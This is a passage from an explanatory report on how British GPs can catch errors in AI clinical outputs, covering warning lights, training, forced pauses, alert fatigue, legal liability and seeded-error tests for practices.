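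The 7.6-point gain is also an average over three flawed cases and three sound ones, and a GP sees a very different mix. Suppose, using invented figures, that the new screen raised scores by 20 points in the flawed cases but lowered them by 4.8 points in the sound ones, because doctors began to doubt good advice. The average gain would be 7.6 points. If only one recommendation in 20 were flawed, the same screen would lower the average score by about 3.6 points. The screen may have done no harm in the sound cases, but a supplier who quotes the trial should be able to give the result for each kind of case.

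The deliberate errors may also have made the light look more reliable than it is. The researchers introduced them rather than using mistakes GPT-5.1 had made itself, so the three models had a fair chance of noticing them. When a model makes its own mistake, whatever led it to the wrong answer may also lead it to rate that answer highly.

The participants differ from most GPs. The trial was open to doctors with provisional registration, so some may have been very junior, and all had taken a long course on LLMs. A GP with no such training might gain more from the light because she would otherwise check less, or she might simply follow the colour.

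### When all the models share an error

The Lahore team averaged three models' ratings so that one overconfident model wouldn't determine the colour of the light. Averaging offers little protection if all three make the same mistake. For example, they might all give a high rating to using the American blood pressure threshold for a British patient, because so much of their training text is American, and the light could then be green. The 15 AI tools tested on bone and joint infections did have some mistakes in common.

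Models can also make the same error because they rely on the same information. If a patient has asthma but nobody has entered it in the record, three models could all read the record correctly and still approve propranolol, and adding a fourth model wouldn't help.

A wrong recommendation shown with a green light may be more dangerous than one with no light. No study has tested this directly, but false reassurance from citations had a large effect in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. A green light could have a similar effect, and it takes even less effort to accept than a citation because there is nothing to open and read.

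Suppliers could reduce the risk by including a check that doesn't use an LLM, such as a simple rule that compares a suggested drug with the patient's allergies and kidney function. The rule will miss many errors, but it is less likely to miss the same ones as the models. Suppliers could also remove the green light and show only warnings, though a doctor may come to read the absence of a warning as approval.

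### What a course for GPs should contain

Most courses available to GPs in 2026 are much shorter than the 20 hours in Lahore. NB Medical, a British company, ran a free 90-minute webinar for GPs in September. *AI Considerations for General Practitioners*, from skillscourses.eu, has eight lessons of about 15 minutes each. The RCGP held a study day in April that covered scribes, triage and administrative work. Collaborative Aotearoa's *AI Learning in Primary Care* gives New Zealand clinicians four online modules.

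Two others come closer to teaching appraisal. The Society of Teachers of Family Medicine (STFM), a US body, has a five-module curriculum on AI in primary care. STFM's *Complete AI/ML Curriculum Available for Free* (2025) describes one module, an hour on the evidence-based evaluation of AI tools. The module should help a GP choose a tool, but judging a single output is a different task. The British training body Skills for Health has a course on generative AI whose aims include recognising invented statements, bias and inappropriate suggestions. Learners also practise deciding whether a task is low risk, needs extra safeguards or is unsafe.

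No published evaluation of these courses appears to have measured whether GPs catch more errors afterwards. STFM (2025) asked for volunteers to help assess its curriculum in a pilot, but doesn't seem to have published results. Surveying doctors' confidence would be a poor substitute, since doctors who feel more confident after a course may check less. The flawed-advice trial in Lahore measured how doctors handled errors, but only after training, so it can't show whether they had improved.

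The mistakes doctors have made in experiments are the best guide to what training should cover. A course based on those mistakes could take about six hours, spread over several weeks, but nobody has tested one like it.

The first hour would cover the tools the practice uses, including which parts of the patient's record each can access and what it leaves out. It would also cover prompting, mainly as a habit of entering facts that could change the answer, such as pregnancy or kidney function. Lessons in clever wording are less useful for catching errors. In the traffic-light trial, the recommendations were written in advance, so prompting skill couldn't have helped the doctors.

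GPs would spend the next hour opening real links from a chatbot's answers and deciding whether each cited passage supports the exact claim. Some passages would support it fully, some would concern a different group of patients, and some would only be about the same disease. GPs also need an hour on alerts and risk scores, working out how many alerts would be correct among their own patients.

GPs should spend most of the remaining time practising on sets of mostly correct outputs with some planted errors, as in the exercises for trainees. The errors should include missed red flags and advice that is right for the disease but wrong for the patient, since these resemble the cases in which the Lahore doctors beat GPT-4o. GPs should get feedback straight after each decision, on good advice they rejected as well as bad advice they followed.

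A final exercise with new cases a month or two later would show whether the skill had lasted. Experienced GPs may find parts of the course too easy, so they could take the final exercise first and skip what they already do well. The material on each tool needs updating whenever the supplier changes the tool, or doctors will look for mistakes that an old version made.

### Explanations on the screen

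Software can also help by explaining its advice, though experiments on this conflict. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that in Jabbour and colleagues' study of biased advice, clinicians' accuracy was 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them. This improvement could easily be due to chance.

A newer radiology study, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, had a better result. The least experienced readers showed automation bias in 41.7% of the cases with manipulated AI output, and in 20.0% when the software also showed explanations for its output. The most experienced readers still made a biased decision in about one in six manipulated cases. The article's description suggests that readers saw the explanations after a first round without them, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

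An AI's explanation may matter less than how easy its answer is to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to corroborate. A screen could make checking easier by showing the patient's latest kidney result next to a suggested dose, or by opening a cited guideline at the relevant sentence. The doctor could then compare the answer with the result or guideline without having to follow the model's reasoning.

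### Forced pauses

A forced pause makes the doctor do something before she can accept the AI's advice. The software might hide the answer until she has entered her own diagnosis, or require a reason before she can copy a treatment plan into the record. The pause is meant to make her think about the case instead of clicking through.

The trial by Everett and colleagues is the closest test. It found no overall benefit from answering before seeing the AI's analysis, but it included no deliberate errors to catch. Some doctors may also treat the required first answer as a formality, as may have happened in the kidney trial by Bentegeac and colleagues.

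In a busy surgery, a pause on every output would probably fail within days. A GP who has to type a reason 30 times a day will start typing the shortest text the box accepts. Goh and colleagues similarly consider reflective practice hard to integrate at scale. A pause has a better chance if it appears only before a few dangerous actions, such as a first prescription of a high-risk drug, and if the GP has to answer a specific question. A GP can answer "Are you sure?" without looking at the record, but would have to check it quickly to answer "Does this patient have asthma?"

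### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings, including true ones, after seeing too many false ones. The Lahore doctors saw six cases in one session, so the trial couldn't show whether they would start dismissing red lights after six months of seeing them.

It also made false alarms unusually rare, because half of the recommendations were wrong. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 15% of right ones. These rates are invented, but the arithmetic would be similar for any imperfect signal:

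| Per 1,000 recommendations | 500 are wrong, as in the trial | 50 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights on wrong advice | 400 | 40 |
| Red lights on right advice | 75 | 143 |
| Share of red lights that are correct | 84% | 22% |

A doctor in the trial would have good reason to take such a light seriously, but for a GP nearly four in five red lights would be false alarms, and that proportion would rise as her AI tool improved. Alert fatigue may be one reason the Kenyan clinicians didn't follow so much of the sound advice that came with red lights, though their trial can't confirm it.

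Making the warning light less sensitive would reduce false alarms but let more errors through. It is probably better to vary the warning by how much harm the mistake could do. A warning about a possible tenfold overdose could interrupt the doctor, while one about the wording of a diet sheet could stay in a corner of the screen. Suppliers could also make the software show the reason for each red light, such as "one model flagged this dose as too high for this patient's kidneys", so that the doctor can dismiss a false alarm in seconds without getting into the habit of dismissing every warning.

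### Protected time

Checking AI outputs takes time, and the evidence on whether giving clinicians more time would help is indirect. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of automated systems in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent verification under heavy mental load. However, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, treats the evidence on whether time pressure worsens automation bias as mixed.

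The Lahore trials suggest that time alone is not enough. The doctors had 75 minutes for six written cases, or 12.5 minutes each. That is longer than many British GP appointments, and they had no patient to talk to or examine. They still did worse when the AI advice contained errors.

Protected time for checking probably helps most when the doctor has a specific source to consult. A minute with the formulary could reveal a dangerous dose that the doctor might miss in ten minutes of rereading a fluent answer. If a practice sets aside 20 minutes for checking at the end of a morning clinic, a late patient or an urgent visit will often take up that time, and some patients may already have gone home with the wrong prescription.

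### Comparing the options

The costs below assume ten-minute appointments, and 20 AI outputs a day that each need a minute to check.

| Measure | Cost | Evidence that it helps doctors catch errors | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 20 hours, or 120 appointments per GP; a two-hour course costs 12 | No trial here compared trained with untrained doctors | Skills fade or the tool changes |
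| Warning signal | Extra LLM use for every recommendation, plus the supplier's development work | One vignette trial, which tested two cues together | The models share an error, or false alarms cause fatigue |
| Forced pause | A few seconds each time, repeated all day | Not tested directly on errors | Doctors enter anything to get past it |
| Protected time | Two appointments per GP per day | Indirect and mixed | Other work fills it, or doctors have nothing to check against |

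The warning signal has the best evidence, though only from one preprint. It may also be the cheapest to run. The LLM in the Kenyan trial cost about four US cents per patient, and even three or four times that would be small next to the cost of a GP's time. But a practice can't add a warning signal to software it has bought, so it has to persuade the supplier to build one and show how it performs on real errors.

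Training is easier to arrange, and a short course built around practice on errors seems a better use of a GP's time than 20 hours of general AI literacy. This judgement rests more on the time each takes than on evidence, because neither has been tested in a trial. Forced pauses are worth using for a few dangerous prescriptions but are likely to irritate doctors elsewhere.

Protected time is the most expensive of the four measures if it covers every output, and the other three depend on it to some extent. A GP who sees a red light and has been taught how to check a dose still needs a minute to open the formulary. If she is already running 20 minutes late, she may accept the dose without checking it.

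## What a practice must do, and how it can test whether checking works

NHS England's guidance *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, last edited in May 2026, already makes clinicians in England who use an AI scribe accountable for the accuracy of what goes into the record. They have to check the notes every time they use the scribe, soon enough for the review to be meaningful, and correct any errors before filing the notes. But every clinician in a practice could follow these instructions and still miss half the errors, and nobody would know unless the practice tested how well they check.

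### Duties in British general practice

No single document sets out what a British practice must do about AI. RCGP's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists more than a dozen documents from different bodies, and notes that no national guidance is written specifically for general practice. Local rules differ too. Fisher (2025), in the Nuffield Trust blog post *AI*, reports that some of England's integrated care boards, which plan local NHS services, encourage practices to test AI tools, while others forbid practices from using them.

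The professional duty is the same everywhere in the UK. The GMC's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* holds doctors responsible for the decisions they take when using AI and expects them to work within the limits of their competence. They must also report adverse incidents involving software if a patient was, or could have been, put at risk. A GP who finds and deletes an invented allergy in an AI scribe's note may therefore still have to report it.

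The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects general practices in England. Its inspectors look for trained staff, risk assessments and a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and what the practice has done about it. They also expect a clinical safety officer, who must be a senior clinician with training in digital safety. The practice has to show, through audits, incident logs or other improvement work, that people oversee the AI's outputs. CQC doesn't prescribe a method, so a practice could offer the tests described below as evidence.

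The rules on scribes changed in the summer of 2026. In a letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the medicines and devices regulator (the MHRA) told NHS trusts and regional boards that a scribe is not a medical device if it is meant only to transcribe and summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. A scribe meant to support diagnosis or treatment remains a device. But a passage in NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* still treats AI summaries as likely to make a scribe a device, so a practice would do well to ask the supplier to confirm in writing whether its product is one.

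Whether a scribe is a medical device matters because only manufacturers of medical devices have a legal duty to monitor their products' safety after selling them. If a scribe is not a medical device, patients depend more on the practice's own monitoring. Either way, NHS England wants practices to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

More changes may follow. In September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, a government-appointed body, published its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework*. The government has not yet responded, so the recommendations are not rules.

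### Duties elsewhere

Australian GPs have the same responsibility but less direction. The Medical Republic reports that none of the National Boards, which register Australian health professionals, requires training in AI, and that nobody certifies clinicians as competent to use it. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's 2025 AI Clinical Use Guide leaves it to clinicians to learn how the tools work, through their organisation or elsewhere.

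The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include much of the AI in medical devices, to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. According to The National Law Review, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

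The Act, as passed in 2024, also required organisations to ensure their staff had enough "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use the tools sensibly. That duty began in February 2025. The European Commission later proposed softening it, so a practice in the EU needs to check the current wording.

The US Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on decision support software in January 2026. Some of this software is not regulated as a medical device. One condition for this exemption is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The condition applies to the product, which can meet it even if clinicians review the basis badly. In the CORA study, physicians could open every source behind an answer, but false support still misled them.

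### Liability for following or rejecting advice

No English court has yet settled how negligence law applies to clinical AI. Until one does, the usual tests apply, according to NHS Resolution's *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues*. Under the Bolam test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did. Under Bolitho, that opinion must also stand up to logical analysis.

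The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group set up to clarify how English law applies to new technology, reached a similar view in a legal statement in July 2026. The law firm Clyde & Co applies the statement to clinical negligence in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). The statement doesn't bind the courts, as another law firm, Stevens & Bolton, points out in *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

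The GP who prescribed nitrofurantoin to a patient with severely reduced kidney function because a chatbot said it was safe may have to defend that decision in court if the patient comes to harm and sues. The court will ask whether responsible GPs would have prescribed the drug without checking the formulary. Blaming the chatbot probably won't help. Clyde & Co says that professionals who fail to oversee an AI system's outputs properly risk a finding of negligence, and that those who don't understand the tool well enough will find it hard to show that they took reasonable care.

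A GP can also be liable for rejecting correct advice. The Taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who, without a logical reason, doesn't use an AI system that is good at finding tumours. A GP who dismisses a correct bowel cancer alert could face a similar argument. A court might not accept "most such alerts are false" as a logical reason, because English guidance recommends urgent referral even at a risk of about 3%. Her defence would be stronger if she had examined the patient and recorded why she thought the alert was wrong.

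The extent of this duty is debatable. Berz argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that doctors have a duty to rely on AI only where their institution has endorsed the tool and the tool is transparent enough for them to make an informed judgement. On that view, a GP takes a bigger legal risk by ignoring an alert from a tool her practice has installed and tested than by ignoring ChatGPT on her own phone.

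In both kinds of case, the patient also has to prove that the mistake probably caused the harm. The man with bowel cancer would have to show that an earlier referral would probably have improved his outcome.

The patient may get no compensation if the GP acted reasonably and the AI was wrong. A negligence claim against the GP would fail, and Clyde & Co think a chatbot may not count as a "product" under the 1987 law on defective products. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the Taskforce found that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harms they couldn't foresee.

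New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* reports a warning from the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, that the same gap could also leave clinicians with all the legal responsibility for a defective system. The society has an interest in limiting its members' liability, but NHS Resolution also expects patients to sue the NHS organisation that treated them far more often than they sue the developer.

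For a GP doing NHS work in England, being able to defend her decision usually matters more than who would pay a claim. NHS Resolution's indemnity schemes cover negligence claims over NHS treatment, even if an employee used an unapproved AI tool. They don't pay to defend criminal charges arising from gross negligence.

NHS Resolution advises organisations to document reasons for following or overriding AI recommendations, and to keep a list of which tools and versions were in use at any time. Clyde & Co want fuller records for chatbots, covering why the clinician used the tool, what they typed, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. A GP couldn't record all that 20 times a day, so it makes more sense to do it for new drugs, changed diagnoses and decisions not to refer.

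### Claims and complaints so far

Clinical AI is still a relatively new source of negligence claims, according to NHS Resolution, but regulators have started receiving complaints about it. HSJ (2026), a news service covering the NHS, found that the GMC received eight complaints in 2025 about doctors' alleged inappropriate use of AI, and six more in the first half of 2026. The GMC closed six of the 2025 complaints without an investigation and investigated the other two, one of which was still open in July 2026. The Nursing and Midwifery Council received four referrals in 2025 and one in the first half of 2026.

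These numbers are tiny compared with the number of doctors who use AI, but they are a poor measure of how often AI causes harm, because a patient whose GP accepted a wrong dose from a chatbot may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

### Why acceptance rates mislead

The software may already record how often clinicians accept AI outputs, so a practice could easily use that figure to judge whether they are checking. It doesn't work. Suppose three clinicians each review 200 outputs, of which 10 are wrong:

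| What the clinician does | Outputs accepted | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects exactly the 10 wrong ones | 95% | 10 | 0 |
| Rejects 10 at random | 95% | 0.5 on average | 9.5 on average |
| Rejects 40, including the 10 wrong ones | 80% | 10 | 30 |

The first two clinicians have the same acceptance rate, but the second has about a 59% chance of catching no errors. The third has a much lower rate and catches as many errors as the first, but also rejects 30 good outputs. An acceptance rate doesn't show how well a clinician catches errors because it leaves out which outputs were wrong. The share of a scribe's text that doctors leave unedited has the same flaw.

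A sudden change in the acceptance rate may still be worth investigating. If a clinician who used to edit most drafts starts accepting nearly all of them, the tool may have improved, or she may have stopped reading them.

Asking clinicians how they check is also unreliable. In an Alan Turing Institute survey mentioned in Pulse, a magazine for GPs, only 1% of doctors said they would follow an AI system's judgement if they disagreed with it. But in the CORA study, physicians who had the right answer switched to the AI's wrong one about a third of the time.

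### A test with seeded errors

To find out how many errors its clinicians catch, a practice needs test material with known errors. The simplest way to make it is for someone to take realistic AI outputs about invented patients and put a mistake in some of them. The clinicians then check the set as they would on a normal day.

The test has to stay out of live records. Planting errors in real notes would make the test more realistic, since clinicians wouldn't know when to expect them. But any error they missed would stay in a patient's record and could lead to a wrong prescription.

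Whoever writes or checks the test knows the answers and can't sit it. A practice with eight clinicians could therefore swap tests with a neighbouring practice, so that all eight can take part:

1. A clinician at the neighbouring practice prepares 30 outputs of the kinds these eight use most, such as scribe notes, chatbot answers and alerts. Ten contain one error each, and 20 are correct. The errors come from incidents at either practice or from published tests, so they include omissions as well as wrong doses.
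2. A second clinician there checks that every error really is one and could matter to a patient, and that the other 20 outputs contain none. They write down the answers before anyone takes the test.
3. Each clinician gets 30 minutes, the usual screen, the formulary, and whatever record or transcript they would normally have. They accept, correct or reject each output.
4. The organiser counts the errors caught and the correct outputs rejected. Without the second count, a clinician could get full marks by rejecting everything. If clinicians also write down their own answers before seeing the AI's, the organiser can calculate the two reliance rates used in the experiments.
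5. Everyone sees the answers the same day and discusses the errors that most people missed.

Testing with scribe notes takes more preparation, because a clinician normally checks them against her memory of the consultation. Someone who helped write the test could play the patient in a short consultation with her, then give her the altered draft. Handing her a transcript is quicker, but it doesn't test whether she would notice an omission when relying on her memory.

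The score will probably overstate how well the clinicians check outputs in daily practice. They know it is a test, no patients are waiting, and a third of the outputs are wrong, far more than they would normally see.

### What the score can tell a practice

Suppose the eight clinicians together catch 52 of the 80 errors they see, or 65%. The 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 75%, so the practice can be fairly sure that its clinicians miss at least a quarter of such errors even when they know they are being tested.

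This interval treats the 80 results as independent, but they aren't, because a careful clinician is likely to do better across all ten errors than a careless one. If we assume a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same clinician, the interval widens to about 51% to 79%. An interval for errors in general would be wider still, because all eight clinicians saw the same ten errors.

The practice can't use the test to rank people. If a clinician catches seven of her ten errors, the confidence interval for her true catch rate runs from about 35% to 93%, so she could be one of the worst checkers in the practice or one of the best. Measuring one person's rate to within 10 percentage points would take nearly 90 errors. With two correct outputs for each wrong one, and a minute per output, that test would last more than four hours. Ranking would also give clinicians a reason to treat the test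 as an exam and to hide their mistakes afterwards.

Looking at the errors one kind at a time is more useful. The 52 catches might break down like this, in invented figures:

| Kind of error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Four wrong medicines, doses or allergies | 29 of 32 (91%) |
| Three other false statements | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| Three omissions | 6 of 24 (25%) |

Clinicians at this practice need to make a habit of listing the main points of a consultation before they open the draft. Alternatively, the practice could stop using the tool where an omission would be dangerous. Telling everyone to check doses more carefully would achieve little.

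A second test a few months later can show whether a change has worked, but only if the effect is large. Starting from 52 of 80, the clinicians would have to catch at least 64 (80%) to make chance an unlikely explanation, even ignoring the correlation between their results. The second test also needs new errors, which may be easier to catch. The practice can allow for this by asking its neighbour for two sets of errors at the start, giving half the clinicians one set and half the other, then swapping the sets for the second test.

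### Why an audit of real notes is not enough

NHS England asks practices to run ongoing audits of the notes that scribes produce. Auditors can find real errors that no one thought to seed, but they can miss a problem if they read only a few notes. In the Californian pilot by Taylor and colleagues, doctors found potentially serious errors in 5.3% of draft notes. If clinicians caught 65% of these before signing, about one signed note in 54 would still contain one. An auditor who read 50 signed notes would then have about a 39% chance of finding none. Finding none would also be compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%.

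The auditor also needs a recording or transcript to compare the notes with. In NHS England's suggested wording for patients, the clinician promises to delete the recording after checking that the notes are accurate. A practice therefore has to decide before the audit whether it can lawfully keep some recordings or transcripts for longer, and tell patients if it does.

### Testing clinicians without the AI

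A seeded-error test measures how well clinicians check an AI output, but not how well they would manage without one. Sánchez concludes that researchers should directly measure performance with and without AI, and a practice can try to do the same.

The simplest way is an old one, which is to have clinicians commit to their own interpretation before they see the machine's. In The Medical Republic, the GP Tony Girgis describes how doctors learned to read electrocardiograms this way, with teachers folding over the part of the printout that showed the machine's interpretation. A practice can do the same with ten stored tracings or photographs of moles. It can also do this with real patients, because the clinician still sees the machine's answer before acting.

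Testing diagnosis requires written cases, which the neighbouring practice can also supply. Each clinician could work through ten, listing the likely causes, the one not to miss and the next step. The cases should include uncommon but dangerous conditions, since GPs probably turn to a chatbot for those. The AI should be off for the whole session, because doctors may put less effort into an answer they can revise later. This may have happened in the kidney trial by Bentegeac and colleagues.

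A group's scores are most useful when compared with its own earlier scores, so the practice needs a set from before it introduces a tool or soon afterwards. If the average then falls from 70% to 60%, the cause may be harder cases or chance. Repeating a few of the old cases helps show whether the new ones were harder, and pooling results with other practices helps reduce the effect of chance. No one has established how often to repeat the test, but once a year seems reasonable for most skills, and more often for a skill that a new tool has just taken over.

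### A log of disagreements

When a clinician overrides an AI output, the reason belongs in the patient's record. A practice can also keep a separate log of overrides, because nobody will see a pattern across hundreds of patient records. Each entry needs only the date, the tool and its version, its output, what the clinician did and why, and a reference for finding out later what happened to the patient.

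Follow-up makes the log useful. If GPs dismissed 30 cancer alerts in the spring, the practice can check in the autumn how many of those patients turned out to have cancer. But 30 cases would reveal only an obvious fault, because subtler ones show up only across far more patients.

The log contains only the disagreements that clinicians noticed, so it misses any error that everyone accepted. The person reviewing the log can reduce this problem by also checking a few randomly chosen accepted outputs each month. A clinician with no entries for three months may hardly use the tool, or she may never question it, so it is worth asking her which.

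Practices will have to report some entries to outside bodies. In England, they report device faults to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme and patient safety events to a national learning service. CQC inspectors check that they have a system for doing so. NHS Resolution wants to hear early about any potential claim for avoidable harm involving AI.

### When the tool is down

NHS England lists system unavailability among the risks of AI scribes and gives 99.9% availability as an example of a contract requirement. A supplier could meet that target and still be down for almost nine hours a year, possibly all on one busy Monday in January.

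The plan for that Monday can fit on one page. It lists who decides that the tool is down and tells everyone else, where to find a blank note template and a copy of the formulary, and who reads patients' online requests if the triage software stops ranking them. It also lists which appointments the practice would postpone, because clinicians will be slower. It is best for GPs to write their notes straight after each patient, because if they wait for the scribe to come back, they will have to rely on memory.

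A silent failure is more dangerous than an obvious one. If a prescribing tool loses its connection to the patient record, it may stop showing warnings while everything else on the screen looks normal. A practice can detect this by using a dummy patient with a recorded penicillin allergy in the supplier's test system. Once a week, someone starts a prescription for that patient for amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, and checks that the warning appears.

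Practices also need to rehearse working without the AI. If each clinician does one session a year with it switched off and fewer patients booked, they will find out whether the template and formulary are in the places listed in the plan. They will also write several full notes unaided, which a colleague can read as part of the yearly test. After a major update to the tool, practices need to repeat the seeded-error test.

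### Who could run this, and what it would cost

In a practice of eight clinicians, the clinical safety officer could organise all of this with help from the practice manager. The times below are estimates for the first year.

| Measure | What takes the time | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded-error test | 6 to write and check the neighbour's test; 30 minutes each to take their own and 30 to discuss it | 14 |
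| Audit of 50 signed notes | 6 minutes per note | 5 |
| Test without AI | 3 to choose the neighbour's cases; 40 minutes each to take their own test; under 3 to mark it | 11 |
| Log of disagreements | Two one-minute entries per clinician per week; an hour's review each quarter | 16 |
| Plan for failure | 3 to write it; 30 extra minutes each for the rehearsal | 7 |

These measures take 53 hours in total over the year, or about 40 ten-minute appointments per clinician. A 20-hour course would take up 120 appointments per clinician. A practice that has time for only one of these measures should probably choose the seeded-error test, because it is the only one that counts the errors clinicians miss under controlled conditions. Every practice also needs the page on what to do when the tool is down, which takes an afternoon to write.

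In a smaller practice, two clinicians who catch 13 of 20 errors between them have an interval of about 41% to 85%, so they will learn which kinds of error they miss but very little about how often they miss them. To get more data, five neighbouring practices could each write part of one test, skip their own part when they sit it, and pool the results. CQC suggests that a practice without its own safety expertise ask its commissioners, its primary care network (a group of neighbouring practices) or an outside provider for help. RCGP wants commissioners to provide this expertise so that each practice doesn't have to find its own.

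Nobody appears to have validated any of these measures for checking AI in general practice. Researchers have used seeded errors in trials to compare groups of doctors, but those trials don't show whether a practice's score predicts how many errors its clinicians miss in routine work. A network of practices could find out by giving its clinicians the seeded-error test and then auditing several hundred of their signed notes against transcripts. Until someone does this, a practice has no basis for setting a pass mark. But if only one of a practice's eight clinicians notices a missing allergy, the practice has enough reason to change how they check.
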